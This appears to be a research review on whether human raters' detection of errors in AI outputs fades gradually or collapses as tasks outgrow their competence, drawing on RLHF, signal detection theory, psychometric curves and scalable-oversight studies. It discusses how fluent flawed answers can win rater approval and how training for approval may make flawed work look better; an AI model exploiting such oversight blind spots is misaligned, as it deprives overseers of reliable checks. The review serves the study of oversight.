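# Does human error detection decline gradually or collapse beyond rater competence?

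## What does it mean for error detection to decline or collapse?

In work on artificial intelligence (AI), error detection is people's ability to notice faults in what an AI system produces, such as a false statement in a summary, a bug in a program, or a step in a proof that does not follow. AI companies use people's judgements to train their systems and count on people to catch mistakes before anyone acts on the results. Both uses assume that the checker can tell good work from bad, and that assumption weakens as the work gets harder. Error detection might decline gradually, with people catching slightly fewer errors at each increase in difficulty, or it might collapse, with people doing well up to some point and then missing nearly everything.

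A rater is a person who judges whether an output is right, or which of two outputs is better. Rater competence is the range of difficulty within which a rater can check an answer. A decline or collapse "beyond competence" is one that happens on tasks above that range.

### How human judgements train a model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers take a language model that only continues text and train it on questions paired with good answers until it follows instructions. Next, raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater will prefer. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring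 answers more likely.

The reward model turns each answer into a single number. The usual formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which converts any difference d into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training shifts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made.

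The formula does not include correctness. If raters tend to prefer a fluent answer with a hidden mistake to a clumsy answer without one, the fluent answer gets the higher score, and the last step of training produces more answers like it. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that developers can optimise against it too hard.

RLHF is also no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Lambert discusses it alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can score the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with a known one. Rater error therefore does the most harm on tasks that no program can score, such as giving advice, writing long arguments or designing a study.

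### Hit rate, false alarms and chance

Suppose raters judge 100 answers, of which 40 contain a flaw.

| | Rater rejects | Rater approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The hit rate is the share of flawed answers that raters reject, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed answers that they approve, here 10 of 40, or 25%. It always equals one minus the hit rate. Some papers call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate, while others use that name for something else. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that raters reject, here 6 of 60, or 10%.

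A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a rater who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. A rater performs at chance when their decisions are unrelated to the flaws. Someone who rejected 36 of these answers at random, the same number as in the table, would on average reject 36% of the flawed answers and 36% of the correct ones. At chance, then, the hit rate equals the false alarm rate, whatever that rate is. When a rater chooses between two outputs, one flawed and one correct, chance is 50%.

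Overall accuracy can hide a failure to detect errors. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a rater who approves all of them is right 60 times but catches no errors. Judgement can also fall below chance, when raters approve flawed answers more often than correct ones. A developer would then do better to reverse their judgements. Two raters who are equally good at telling flawed from correct answers (equal sensitivity) may have different hit rates because one needs more evidence before rejecting an answer (a stricter criterion).

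To fill in such a table, someone has to know which answers are flawed, and on hard tasks perhaps nobody does. One remedy is to plant known errors and count how often raters find them. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, recommended this test, but conceded in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that people who plant flaws may choose ones that are not very hard to find.

### Difficulty, subtlety and the capability gap

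Leike's caveat depends on distinguishing task difficulty, error subtlety and the capability gap, which people often conflate when they discuss oversight. Difficulty is a property of the task, and researchers can measure it by the share of people who fail to solve it. Subtlety is a property of the particular error. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the system.

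How hard an error is to spot depends on more than the difficulty of the task or the skill gap between the rater and whoever did the work. A sudoku may be too hard for most people who try it, yet two 7s in one row of a completed grid are an obvious error. Copying out a page of telephone numbers is easy, but a reader can still miss two swapped digits halfway down. A chess program may be far stronger than any spectator, but the spectator can see who won, and as Leike remarked, that doesn't require understanding the strategy. Programmers overlook bugs even in the code of colleagues no better than themselves, and Leike took the amount of buggy software in the world as evidence of this.

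In AI systems the three probably rise together. A harder task tends to need a longer answer, which leaves more room for small mistakes, and a stronger system presumably makes fewer crude mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to see. If raters do worse on a new model's work than on its predecessor's, that alone does not show which of the three is responsible. Researchers describing the shape of a decline also need to specify the variable on the horizontal axis, because the same judgements could look gradual against difficulty and steep against the capability gap. That variable has to be measured independently of the ratings. If researchers called an item hard because raters misjudged it, detection would fall with difficulty by definition.

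### Solving a problem and checking a solution

Raters do not need to be able to do the work they check, although that ability often helps. In everyday life, some people can both do a task and check it, some can only do it, some can only check it, and some can do neither.

- Most adults can add up a restaurant bill and can check the waiter's total, usually by adding it up again.
- Many people who cannot finish a hard crossword can confirm that a friend's completed grid fits the clues.
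- Anyone can write their own signature, but, as Leike observed, deciding whether a given scribble is your signature is harder.
- Someone who speaks no Finnish can neither translate a contract into Finnish nor judge a translation.

Leike nevertheless treated "evaluation is easier than generation" as a general principle with exceptions, and there are decent reasons for it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to the distinction in cognitive science between recall and recognition, since remembering a name is harder than picking it from a list. Similarly, some problems in computer science take very long to solve but little time to check. Sudoku is one, according to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), while checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers multiplied by a fixed rule) offers no such shortcut. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives cases where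 checking is harder than producing. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that can be proposed in one sentence would take years to test.

One reason for the exceptions is that a solver chooses the answer and a checker does not. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues formally that a generator needs only one correct answer, whereas a verifier has to judge any answer it is given, including cases near the boundary between right and wrong. For example, anyone can name a mushroom that is safe to eat by picking one sold in supermarkets, but it takes an expert to judge an arbitrary mushroom from the woods. Raters of AI outputs likewise have to judge answers they did not choose.

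A recent case from mathematics shows that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. The Jacobian conjecture, as stated in Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), holds that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map scales volume near each point, is a non-zero constant. The question had been open since 1939. In July 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced a map in three variables that meets this condition but sends three different inputs to the same output, so it has no inverse. Substitution and arithmetic are enough to confirm that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), and routine calculus confirms that the determinant is constant and non-zero. The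 answer was easy to check because it was a counterexample. If the model had instead produced a three-hundred-page proof that the conjecture was true, readers would have had to check every step, because a single bad one would have invalidated the proof.

Raters may be competent to judge work well beyond what they could produce themselves, and how far beyond depends on the task. The limit of their competence does not necessarily change when AI systems improve.

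### Scalable oversight

Leike built his 2023 talk around that last point. He drew one line for the difficulty of tasks AI can handle, which rises with progress, and another for the difficulty of tasks humans can reliably evaluate, which does not. He expected RLHF to start failing around where the lines cross.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as protocols by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compare two definitions of the term. The 2016 definition concerned making good use of limited human attention, while the 2022 definition, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, concerned supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.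 *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, likewise lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as separate obstacles.

It is debatable whether the volume of AI output or its difficulty will limit human error detection first. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human checking long before the output passes expert understanding, and they note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. A rater may miss a bug for lack of time or lack of competence, but more time would help only in the first case.

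To study the second situation before it becomes universal, Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge how well they did. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. The design lets researchers study tasks beyond the participants' competence while experts can still check the results. As Leike noted, it stops working once researchers have no experts they can trust on the task.

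### The three candidate shapes

Leike's crossing lines indicate where trouble should start. They leave open how quickly detection falls on the far side.

Detection declines gradually if it falls steadily over a wide range of difficulty, and collapses if it falls to near chance over a narrow range. For example, if problems are sorted into five bands from easiest to hardest and the false alarm rate is 10% throughout, gradual decline might give hit rates of 90, 75, 60, 45 and 30%, while collapse might give 90, 88, 86, 22 and 14%. Both sets average 60%, so a single pooled hit rate cannot distinguish them, and a study has to measure detection at several levels of difficulty to determine the shape. A third possibility is that the shape depends on the domain. The same rater's detection might decline gradually on essays, collapse on proofs, and stay high on sudoku, where checking a solution is easy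 however hard the puzzle is.

The natural way to judge whether error detection falls over a "narrow" range of difficulty is to compare that range with the step between one AI system and the next. A fall spread over ten successive models is gradual for practical purposes, but if a single new release crosses the same range, the people checking its work experience a collapse, whatever the shape of the curve.

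If detection declines gradually, training labels on hard items still tend to be correct, so developers can offset some of the noise by collecting more of them. Labels on items beyond the point of collapse carry almost no information about flaws, however many are collected. When people use each generation of AI to help check the next, taking a slightly oversized step reduces accuracy a little if the decline is gradual, but can make the check nearly useless if it is steep. A gradual decline also shows up in the hit rate while there is still time to respond, whereas in the collapse sketched above, the hit rate in the third band is still 86%, almost as high as in the first. If the shape depends on the domain, finding a gradual decline in one kind of work does not justify trusting raters in another.

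## What shapes do psychometric functions and signal detection theory predict?

A rater's hit rate can fall because flaws have become harder to see, or because the rater has become more reluctant to object. Psychologists separate these causes with signal detection theory, a model of how an observer decides whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. They describe how performance changes with difficulty by fitting a curve called the psychometric function. The curve is usually S-shaped and can have any slope, so it can describe either a gradual decline or a collapse. Only measurement can show which occurs, and several common ways of summarising ratings can make the curve look steeper or shallower than it is.

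### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a single number can represent how suspicious a rater is after reading an answer. Correct answers arouse varying degrees of suspicion, because some of them look odd, and flawed answers arouse more on average. The two ranges overlap, so a fluent flawed answer may arouse less suspicion than a clumsy correct one. The rater sets a cut-off and rejects every answer above it.

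In the standard version of the theory, both ranges are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but both quantities follow from the rater's decisions, by formulas that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of how language models decide whether to act:

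d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If the correct answers are centred at 0, the flawed answers at d′ and the cut-off is at k, then z(false alarm rate) is −k and z(hit rate) is d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k and leaves d′, the sensitivity.

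A rater who rejects 75% of flawed answers and 10% of correct ones has a d′ of 0.67 + 1.28 = 1.96 and a c of 0.30. A positive c means some reluctance to reject. A rater who rejects 90% of flawed answers and 25% of correct ones also has a d′ of 1.96, but a c of −0.30. The two raters are equally sensitive, and either could match the other by moving the cut-off. But the cut-off still affects outcomes. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) applies the theory to a model that assesses building damage, where a higher c means that people may keep occupying more damaged buildings.

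*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. It distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible and observable from whether the overseer can notice and discriminate them. A failure of either kind lowers d′. A rater who isn't allowed to look up citations has no cue that one is invented, so training will not help, but it might help a rater who overlooks a sign error in a visible line of algebra.

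Perfect scores need an adjustment because z(100%) is infinite. The usual one adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people trying to tell AI teammates from human ones. With this adjustment, a rater who catches 20 out of 20 flaws has a hit rate of 97.6% and a z of 1.98, while one who catches 100 out of 100 has a z of 2.58. Near the ceiling, d′ therefore depends partly on how many items the researchers used.

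### From sensitivity to accuracy

If half the answers are flawed and the criterion is neutral (c = 0), accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts standard deviations back into a proportion. Raters who choose between a flawed and a correct answer are somewhat more accurate at the same sensitivity, because they have evidence about both. Their accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), the two-option case of the general forced-choice formula in Bradley and Massof (2019), *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*.

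| d′ | Judging one answer at a time | Choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 98% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The same loss of sensitivity lowers accuracy more when sensitivity is already low. When raters judge one answer at a time, accuracy falls by 9 percentage points as d′ drops from 3 to 2, and by 19 as it drops from 1 to 0. If sensitivity fell at a constant rate as tasks got harder, accuracy would fall slowly at first and then faster, even without any abrupt change in the raters.

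That effect is too mild to produce a collapse, which requires d′ to drop quickly. The two invented series of hit rates used earlier to illustrate gradual decline and collapse both assume a false alarm rate of 10%. The gradual series (90, 75, 60, 45 and 30%) corresponds to d′ values of 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8. The collapsing series (90, 88, 86, 22 and 14%) corresponds to 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and most of the loss occurs between the third and fourth bands.

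### When only the criterion moves

Accuracy can also fall while sensitivity stays about the same, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy*. The study used five language models as overseers and no human raters. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended something to a user, such as a French restaurant in Nashville for someone with requirements for budget, food and service. The recommendation either was correct or broke one requirement, and when it broke one, the customer reviews shown with it included one that exposed the fault. The overseer had to accept or reject the recommendation.

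The researchers varied the procedural trace, an account of the steps that the assistant claimed to have taken. Practitioners worry that such accounts make overseers gullible. Some recommendations had no trace, some a four-step summary, and some a detailed walk through every requirement. The most elaborate trace added an explicit claim to have verified the requirement that the flawed recommendations broke. The following results, across all five models, come from the half of the conditions in which the reviews had no label to show which restaurant each was about.

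| Trace | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer traces lowered the overseers' accuracy because they rejected more correct work, which accuracy alone can't distinguish from missing more errors. They missed almost no errors, and across the whole experiment 98% of their correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. The effect varied a lot between models. When reviews weren't labelled with their restaurant, the false alarm rate of Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to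 37%. Labelling the reviews cut qwen3-next-80b's rate from 96% to 65%.

Chen and colleagues argue that the remedy for low sensitivity is a more capable overseer, while the remedy for a badly placed criterion is to recalibrate the current one. They also calculate that, at these rates, a detailed trace is worth having only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

The evidence that sensitivity did not fall is good, but the exact values of d′ are less informative than they appear. Each row rests on about 285 judgements of flawed recommendations. After the adjustment for perfect scores, catching all 285 counts as a hit rate of 99.8%, which limits d′ to about 2.7 when the false-alarm rate is 60%. The last two rows are at that limit. The errors were also easy to find because the disconfirming review was always on screen, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether a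 trace could mask a concealed error. The study therefore shows that a criterion can move by itself, but not how quickly sensitivity falls when errors become hard to see.

### The psychometric function

Signal detection theory, as set out so far, covers one level of difficulty at a time. The psychometric function joins the levels into a curve. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, use it for experiments on perception, where performance improves as a stimulus gets stronger, for example as a faint pattern gains contrast. For raters the horizontal axis runs the other way, from easy to difficult. With a logistic curve, the probability of a correct judgement at difficulty D is

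P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + e^(β(D − α)))

The four parameters are as follows.

- The threshold, α, is the difficulty at which performance is halfway between its ceiling and its floor.
- The slope, β, sets how quickly performance falls around the threshold.
- The guess rate, γ, is the floor, where raters end up when they can see no difference between flawed and correct work.
- The lapse rate, λ, is the share of mistakes that raters make even on the easiest items, for instance because their attention wandered.

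The floor is the chance level for the task. It is 50% when a rater chooses between two outputs and equals the false alarm rate when a rater accepts or rejects single answers. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* sets the floor at 0 for yes/no tasks, but Wichmann and Hill note that it depends on the observer in such tasks.

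For example, suppose raters choosing between two outputs have a threshold of 5 on some difficulty scale, a guess rate of 50% and a lapse rate of 2%. The table gives their accuracy for a shallow slope and a steep one.

| Difficulty | Shallow slope (β = 0.5) | Steep slope (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 98% |
| 4 | 80% | 97% |
| 5 | 74% | 74% |
| 6 | 68% | 51% |
| 7 | 63% | 50% |

Both columns come from the same equation and agree at the threshold. Raters fall from 90% to 10% of their ability above the floor over 4.4/β units of difficulty, which is 8.8 units for the shallow curve and 1.1 for the steep one. If each new AI system made the work two units harder, raters with the shallow curve would take about four releases to fall that far, while raters with the steep curve could do so in one.

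Careless mistakes can make a steep curve look shallow. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer in a visual detection task who has completed all but one of 300 trials, in six blocks of 50, with no mistakes at the highest intensity. On the final trial the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong, so the score in that block drops from 100% to 98%. If the researchers assume that observers never lapse, this one trial cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve with a ceiling of 100% makes a mistake on a very easy trial almost impossible, so the fit can accommodate the mistake only by flattening the whole curve. When the fit allows a small lapse rate, the slope is 1.062, almost unchanged.

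People who rate AI outputs for hours probably lapse more often than observers in a perception laboratory. Ignoring these lapses would bias an analysis towards finding gradual decline.

### Rater ability and item difficulty on one scale

A light has a measurable brightness, but an exam question has no physical quantity that makes it hard. Educational testers work out its difficulty from how people answer it, using item response theory, which puts the ability of each person, θ, and the difficulty of each question, b, on one scale. The three common models give the probability of a correct answer as

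- σ(θ − b) in the Rasch model,
- σ(a(θ − b)) in the two-parameter model,
- g + (1 − g) × σ(a(θ − b)) in the three-parameter model.

Here σ is the logistic function, which also turns score differences into preference probabilities in a reward model. The parameter a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates people just above its difficulty from people just below, and g is the chance of guessing right. The three-parameter model is a psychometric function with no lapses, in which a sets the slope and the threshold is the point where ability equals difficulty. Elo ratings in chess likewise put two opponents on one scale, and researchers have used them to measure the gap between an AI overseer and the system it oversees.

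Applied to raters, the Rasch model implies that greater ability shifts the detection curve along the difficulty axis without changing its shape. The two-parameter model gives each item its own slope, called its discrimination, so the shape could depend on the domain. The same rater's error detection might show something like a collapse on proofs, if they have high discrimination, and a gradual decline on essays, if they have low discrimination.

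Bradley and Massof connect this framework to signal detection by setting d′ equal to θ − b. They tested the approach on 50 visually impaired people, who were shown sets of three photographs of a face and asked to identify the person's gender, pick out the photograph with a different expression and name that expression. From the answers alone, they placed 192 items and all the participants on a common scale in d′ units. They also proved that the Rasch model is a special case of signal detection theory, and a good approximation when items have few response options and all have the same number of them.

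They are less keen on the discrimination parameter, because when it varies between items, two people can disagree about which of two items is harder. This is awkward for a measurement scale, but it may describe rating accurately. A lawyer and a programmer would probably rank the difficulty of a list of AI mistakes differently, in which case there is no single difficulty scale on which to plot the curve.

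The models also make different predictions for tasks far beyond a rater's competence. In the three-parameter model with a guess rate of 50%, accuracy in a choice between two outputs levels off at 50%. If d′ equals ability minus difficulty, it becomes negative once difficulty exceeds ability, and at a d′ of −2 the rater would pick the better output only 8% of the time. A negative d′ means inverted judgement, where flawed work looks better than correct work. A rater who couldn't see a flaw would have a d′ of 0. For d′ to be negative, something has to make the flawed version more attractive, as training for human approval might.

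Item response theory cannot settle the question of shape by itself, however. Its models assume a logistic curve and estimate item difficulties from the same responses they are fitting, so they space the items to make the responses fit that curve. If detection dropped sharply between two neighbouring items, the model could place them far apart, and the curve would remain smooth. To avoid this, researchers can estimate difficulty from one group's attempts to solve the problems, then plot a separate group of raters' detection rates against it.

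Raters' own sense of difficulty is not a safe substitute. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) compare three measures: how well people understand a choice, how random their choices are, and how confident they feel. They prove that, in general, knowing how two situations rank on any two of these measures does not determine how they rank on the third. Confidence and understanding do coincide in tasks that reward only correctness, provided that people process evidence as ideal reasoners would, which overseers may not. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

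### Averages can hide a collapse

In a hypothetical group of ten raters and ten bands of difficulty, each rater catches 95% of flaws up to a personal limit and 15% beyond it. The limits run from band 1, the easiest, to band 10, with one rater's limit at each band. The group catches 95% of flaws in band 1 and loses 8 points with each band, reaching 23% in band 10. The group's curve is a straight line, although nine of the ten raters lose 80 points in a single step.

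Averaging can also hide sudden jumps in research on learning, where the horizontal axis is practice instead of difficulty. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy at different moments, and the average was a gradual curve that described none of them. When Smith and Ell aligned the learners' curves at the moment of each jump, the average showed the jump again. They then aligned data from people who had learned to sort images by a rule. Accuracy rose from about 55% to about 96%, with nearly all of the gain between one block of six trials and the next.

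The review *Slow or sudden* traces warnings about group averages back to the 1930s, but researchers still draw conclusions from such averages. In *Revisiting Hebb*, Musfeld and Oberauer (2026) fitted a model with a separate starting point and learning rate for each person to two experiments on learning repeated lists, with about 300 participants each. They found that learning typically started after a delay and was then steeper than the average curve suggested. Psychologists had long believed that people learn such lists gradually, because average recall rises a little with every repetition. These studies show that a smooth group curve is no evidence that raters fail gradually, but they do not show that raters fail abruptly, since none of them concerns error detection.

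Averaging over errors can also make detection appear to decline smoothly, even when no individual error gradually becomes harder to see. Suppose that some errors are plain to every rater (d′ = 3), the rest are invisible (d′ = 0), and the false alarm rate is 10%. As the share of invisible errors rises from none to a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of them, the hit rate falls from 96% to 74%, 53%, 31% and 10%.

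The group average is still the right figure if a developer assigns each item to a randomly chosen rater, because the average hit rate then determines the quality of the labels. If instead all ten raters judge every answer, and the developer rejects those that at least six of them reject, the panel catches 97% of flaws in band 4, 46% in band 6 and 6% in band 8, assuming that the raters err independently. The average rater's hit rate falls only from 71% to 55% to 39% over the same bands. Voting improves the labels as long as most raters are within their limits and makes them worse beyond that point, so the panel's hit rate can collapse even when the group average declines gradually.

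### Small losses multiply

Many tasks consist of a chain of steps, and a rater has to judge all of them. If each check is right 99% of the time and the checks are independent, the chance of judging 20 steps without a mistake is 0.99^20, or 82%. At 95% reliability per step the chance is 36%, less than half as high, and at 90% it is 12%. Longer chains also lower the chance. At 95% per step, it is 77% for 5 steps, 60% for 10 and 8% for 50. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so reliability per step probably falls as the number of steps grows.

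A rater who judges each step of a proof correctly 95% of the time has a 95% chance of catching the one bad step in a flawed 20-step proof. The same rater has only a 36% chance of getting through a sound 20-step proof without a false alarm. Raters who reject about two thirds of sound proofs are not much use, so they would presumably demand more evidence before objecting, which lowers the hit rate.

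In signal detection theory, a rater who is 95% reliable on both sound and faulty steps has a sensitivity (d′) of 3.3. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a 20-step proof down to 10%, the rater can wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sound steps, and at that criterion the chance of catching a single bad step is 77%. If d′ falls to 2, that chance drops to 29%. On a one-step problem with the same 10% limit, the same fall in d′ lowers the hit rate only from 98% to 76%. A moderate decline on short tasks can therefore look like a collapse on long ones, without any sudden change in raters' sensitivity.

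The calculation assumes that a rater can check the work only by checking every step. It does not apply to the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which anyone can confirm by substitution, no matter how long it took to find. It also does not hold if mistakes cluster, for instance because a rater who misunderstands a definition misjudges every step that uses it.

### Accuracy below one half

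Raters can be right less than half the time and still be more likely to reject a wrong output than a correct one. Suppose that 70% of outputs are wrong, and that raters approve 70% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, they correctly approve 210 and correctly reject 245, which gives an accuracy of 45.5%. They reject 35% of wrong outputs (the hit rate) and 30% of correct ones (the false alarm rate), so d′ is −0.39 + 0.52, or about 0.14. They have very little ability to detect flaws, but their judgements are not inverted, because d′ is positive.

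If a developer reversed every verdict, accuracy would rise from 45.5% to 54.5%, but the outputs selected for training would be worse. Of the outputs the raters approved, 32% are correct, slightly more than the 30% in the whole set. Of those they rejected, which would go into training after the reversal, only 27% are correct.

These oddities arise because accuracy depends on the mix of items as well as on the rater. Where positive cases are common, as *FearCaut-Qwen* points out for seriously damaged buildings, calling them more readily raises accuracy even if discrimination stays the same or gets worse. Averaging the accuracy on positive and negative items removes the effect of the mix but not of the criterion. Dong and colleagues describe two small language models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, that score 0.65 and 0.64 on this measure in a test of when to use a tool. One rarely uses the tool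 even when it should, and the other uses it in most cases, including many where it should not.

The share of flawed outputs presumably rises with difficulty, which affects any accuracy curve. When 10% of outputs are flawed, the rater with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10% is right 89% of the time, and 3% of the approved outputs are flawed. If 70% are flawed and neither rate changes, the rater is right 80% of the time, and 39% of the approved outputs are flawed. The quality of approved work can therefore fall sharply even if the rater remains just as good at detecting errors.

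### Data that would separate the two shapes

Telling gradual decline from collapse requires more than two levels of difficulty, because any two points fit a shallow curve as well as a steep one. Some items should be so easy that raters miss errors only through lapses, and others so hard that performance reaches its floor. Wichmann and Hill warn that without samples at high performance, a fit can return a misleadingly large lapse rate. The remaining items should be closely spaced in difficulty around the expected threshold, because a wide gap between levels can hide a sudden drop.

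Researchers also need many judgements from each rater at each level. With 50 flawed answers, a hit rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. With 10, the margin is about 31 points, too wide to distinguish the gradual series' 45% in band four from the collapsing series' 22%. Testing seven levels with 50 flawed and 50 correct answers at each would take 700 judgements per rater, or about 58 hours at five minutes per judgement.

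When raters' hit rate falls, their false alarm rate on correct answers helps to explain why. If the false alarm rate stays constant, they are losing the ability to see flaws. If it falls too, they may only have become more reluctant to object.

With such data, researchers can estimate a threshold and a slope for each rater, as Musfeld and Oberauer did for learners, or line up the raters at the point where each one fails. Smith and Ell caution that lining people up can create a jump where none exists, because the block just before someone reaches the criterion for success must contain a low score. Otherwise, the person would have met the criterion earlier. Using 676 simulated learners whose true abilities they knew, they found that the distortion was negligible for jumps as large as those in their data. It could matter for a smaller drop, so a study of raters would need a similar check.

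Finally, researchers should compare the fitted curve with a step function. Dong and colleagues asked language models whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation, and scored the strength of the evidence for each question on a seven-level scale. They fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers, and that curve alone would suggest a gradual response. In 19 of the 21 models with the most reliable fits, however, the rate of "yes" answers jumped significantly between two neighbouring levels and was flat on either side. A step function predicted answers outside the fitted data as well as the logistic curve did.

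## What shape appears when detection is measured across different kinds of task?

Testing whether the shape of the curve depends on the domain requires placing different kinds of task on one scale of difficulty and having similar people check all of them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) did this for five kinds of task in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. For simple addition and anagrams, they found a range of difficulty in which people rarely accepted wrong answers as correct. They found no such range for geography, science questions and text transformations, even among the easiest items.

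The answers came from language models released between 2020 and 2023. The article covers 32 of them (ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by researchers). Most of the article concerns how often the models fail. The evidence about detection comes from two surveys, one in which people estimated how hard the tasks were and one in which they judged models' answers.

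### Five kinds of task on one scale

The difficulty score runs from 0 to 100 and represents the percentage of attempts at which people expect the average person to fail.

| Task | Feature that sets the difficulty | An easier example (score) | A harder example (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) | 1893603010323501638430 + 98832380858765261900 (99) |
| Anagrams | Number of letters | "efe" (18) | "elmtweoascnednkg" (97) |
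| Geography | How little known the city is | The largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) | The largest city within 39 km of Akil (99.9) |
| Science questions | Human ratings of difficulty | What shining a light through a diamond can do (37) | The missing reagents in a reaction (99.97) |
| Text transformations | Length of the texts and number of edits between them | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) | Listing a patient's prescribed drugs alphabetically (65) |

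For most of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues considered several measurable features and kept the one that best matched people's expectations. For the science questions, they combined existing human ratings. They then used a logistic curve to convert each feature into the common score.

The people who judged the models' answers had no influence on these difficulty scores, so the scores are independent of their ratings. But the scores measure how difficult people expect tasks to be, which may differ from how often they would fail. Zhou and colleagues also advise caution with small differences.

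The five tasks also cover different parts of the scale. The article's three example geography questions all score above 91, while its example text transformations score 39, 55 and 65.

### Which wrong answers people accepted

Zhou and colleagues recruited the raters through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. Most were not experts in any of the subjects. The main article does not give their number. The raters classified model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or chose "unsure". An avoidant output is a refusal, an excuse or a text that does not answer the question.

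Error detection appears to decline as addition gets harder. Participants rarely accepted errors in easy sums, but did so more often in harder ones. Detection also appears to decline for anagrams, but the decline starts at a higher difficulty. This evidence doesn't show whether either decline was sharp enough to count as a collapse, because the main article reports no slopes and its curves pool the participants, which can make sudden individual drops look gradual.

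In the other three tasks, accepted errors were too common at every level of difficulty for Zhou and colleagues to call any range safe. In geography, this may be because even the easiest questions are beyond most raters' competence. If so, the curve will be high and flat whether detection declined gradually or collapsed before that point. This explanation fits text transformations and science questions less well, because some of them are fairly easy. People expected about 60% of attempts at extracting the domain from an email address to succeed, yet even the easiest text transformations had no safe range.

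The only figure for how often raters accepted errors is second-hand. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, the volunteers typically accepted between 10 and 40% of wrong answers as correct. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the study, concluded that people "are not able to supervise these models". If the range is accurate, that seems too strong, because the volunteers did not accept the other 60 to 90%, although they presumably marked some of these as unsure instead of rejecting them.

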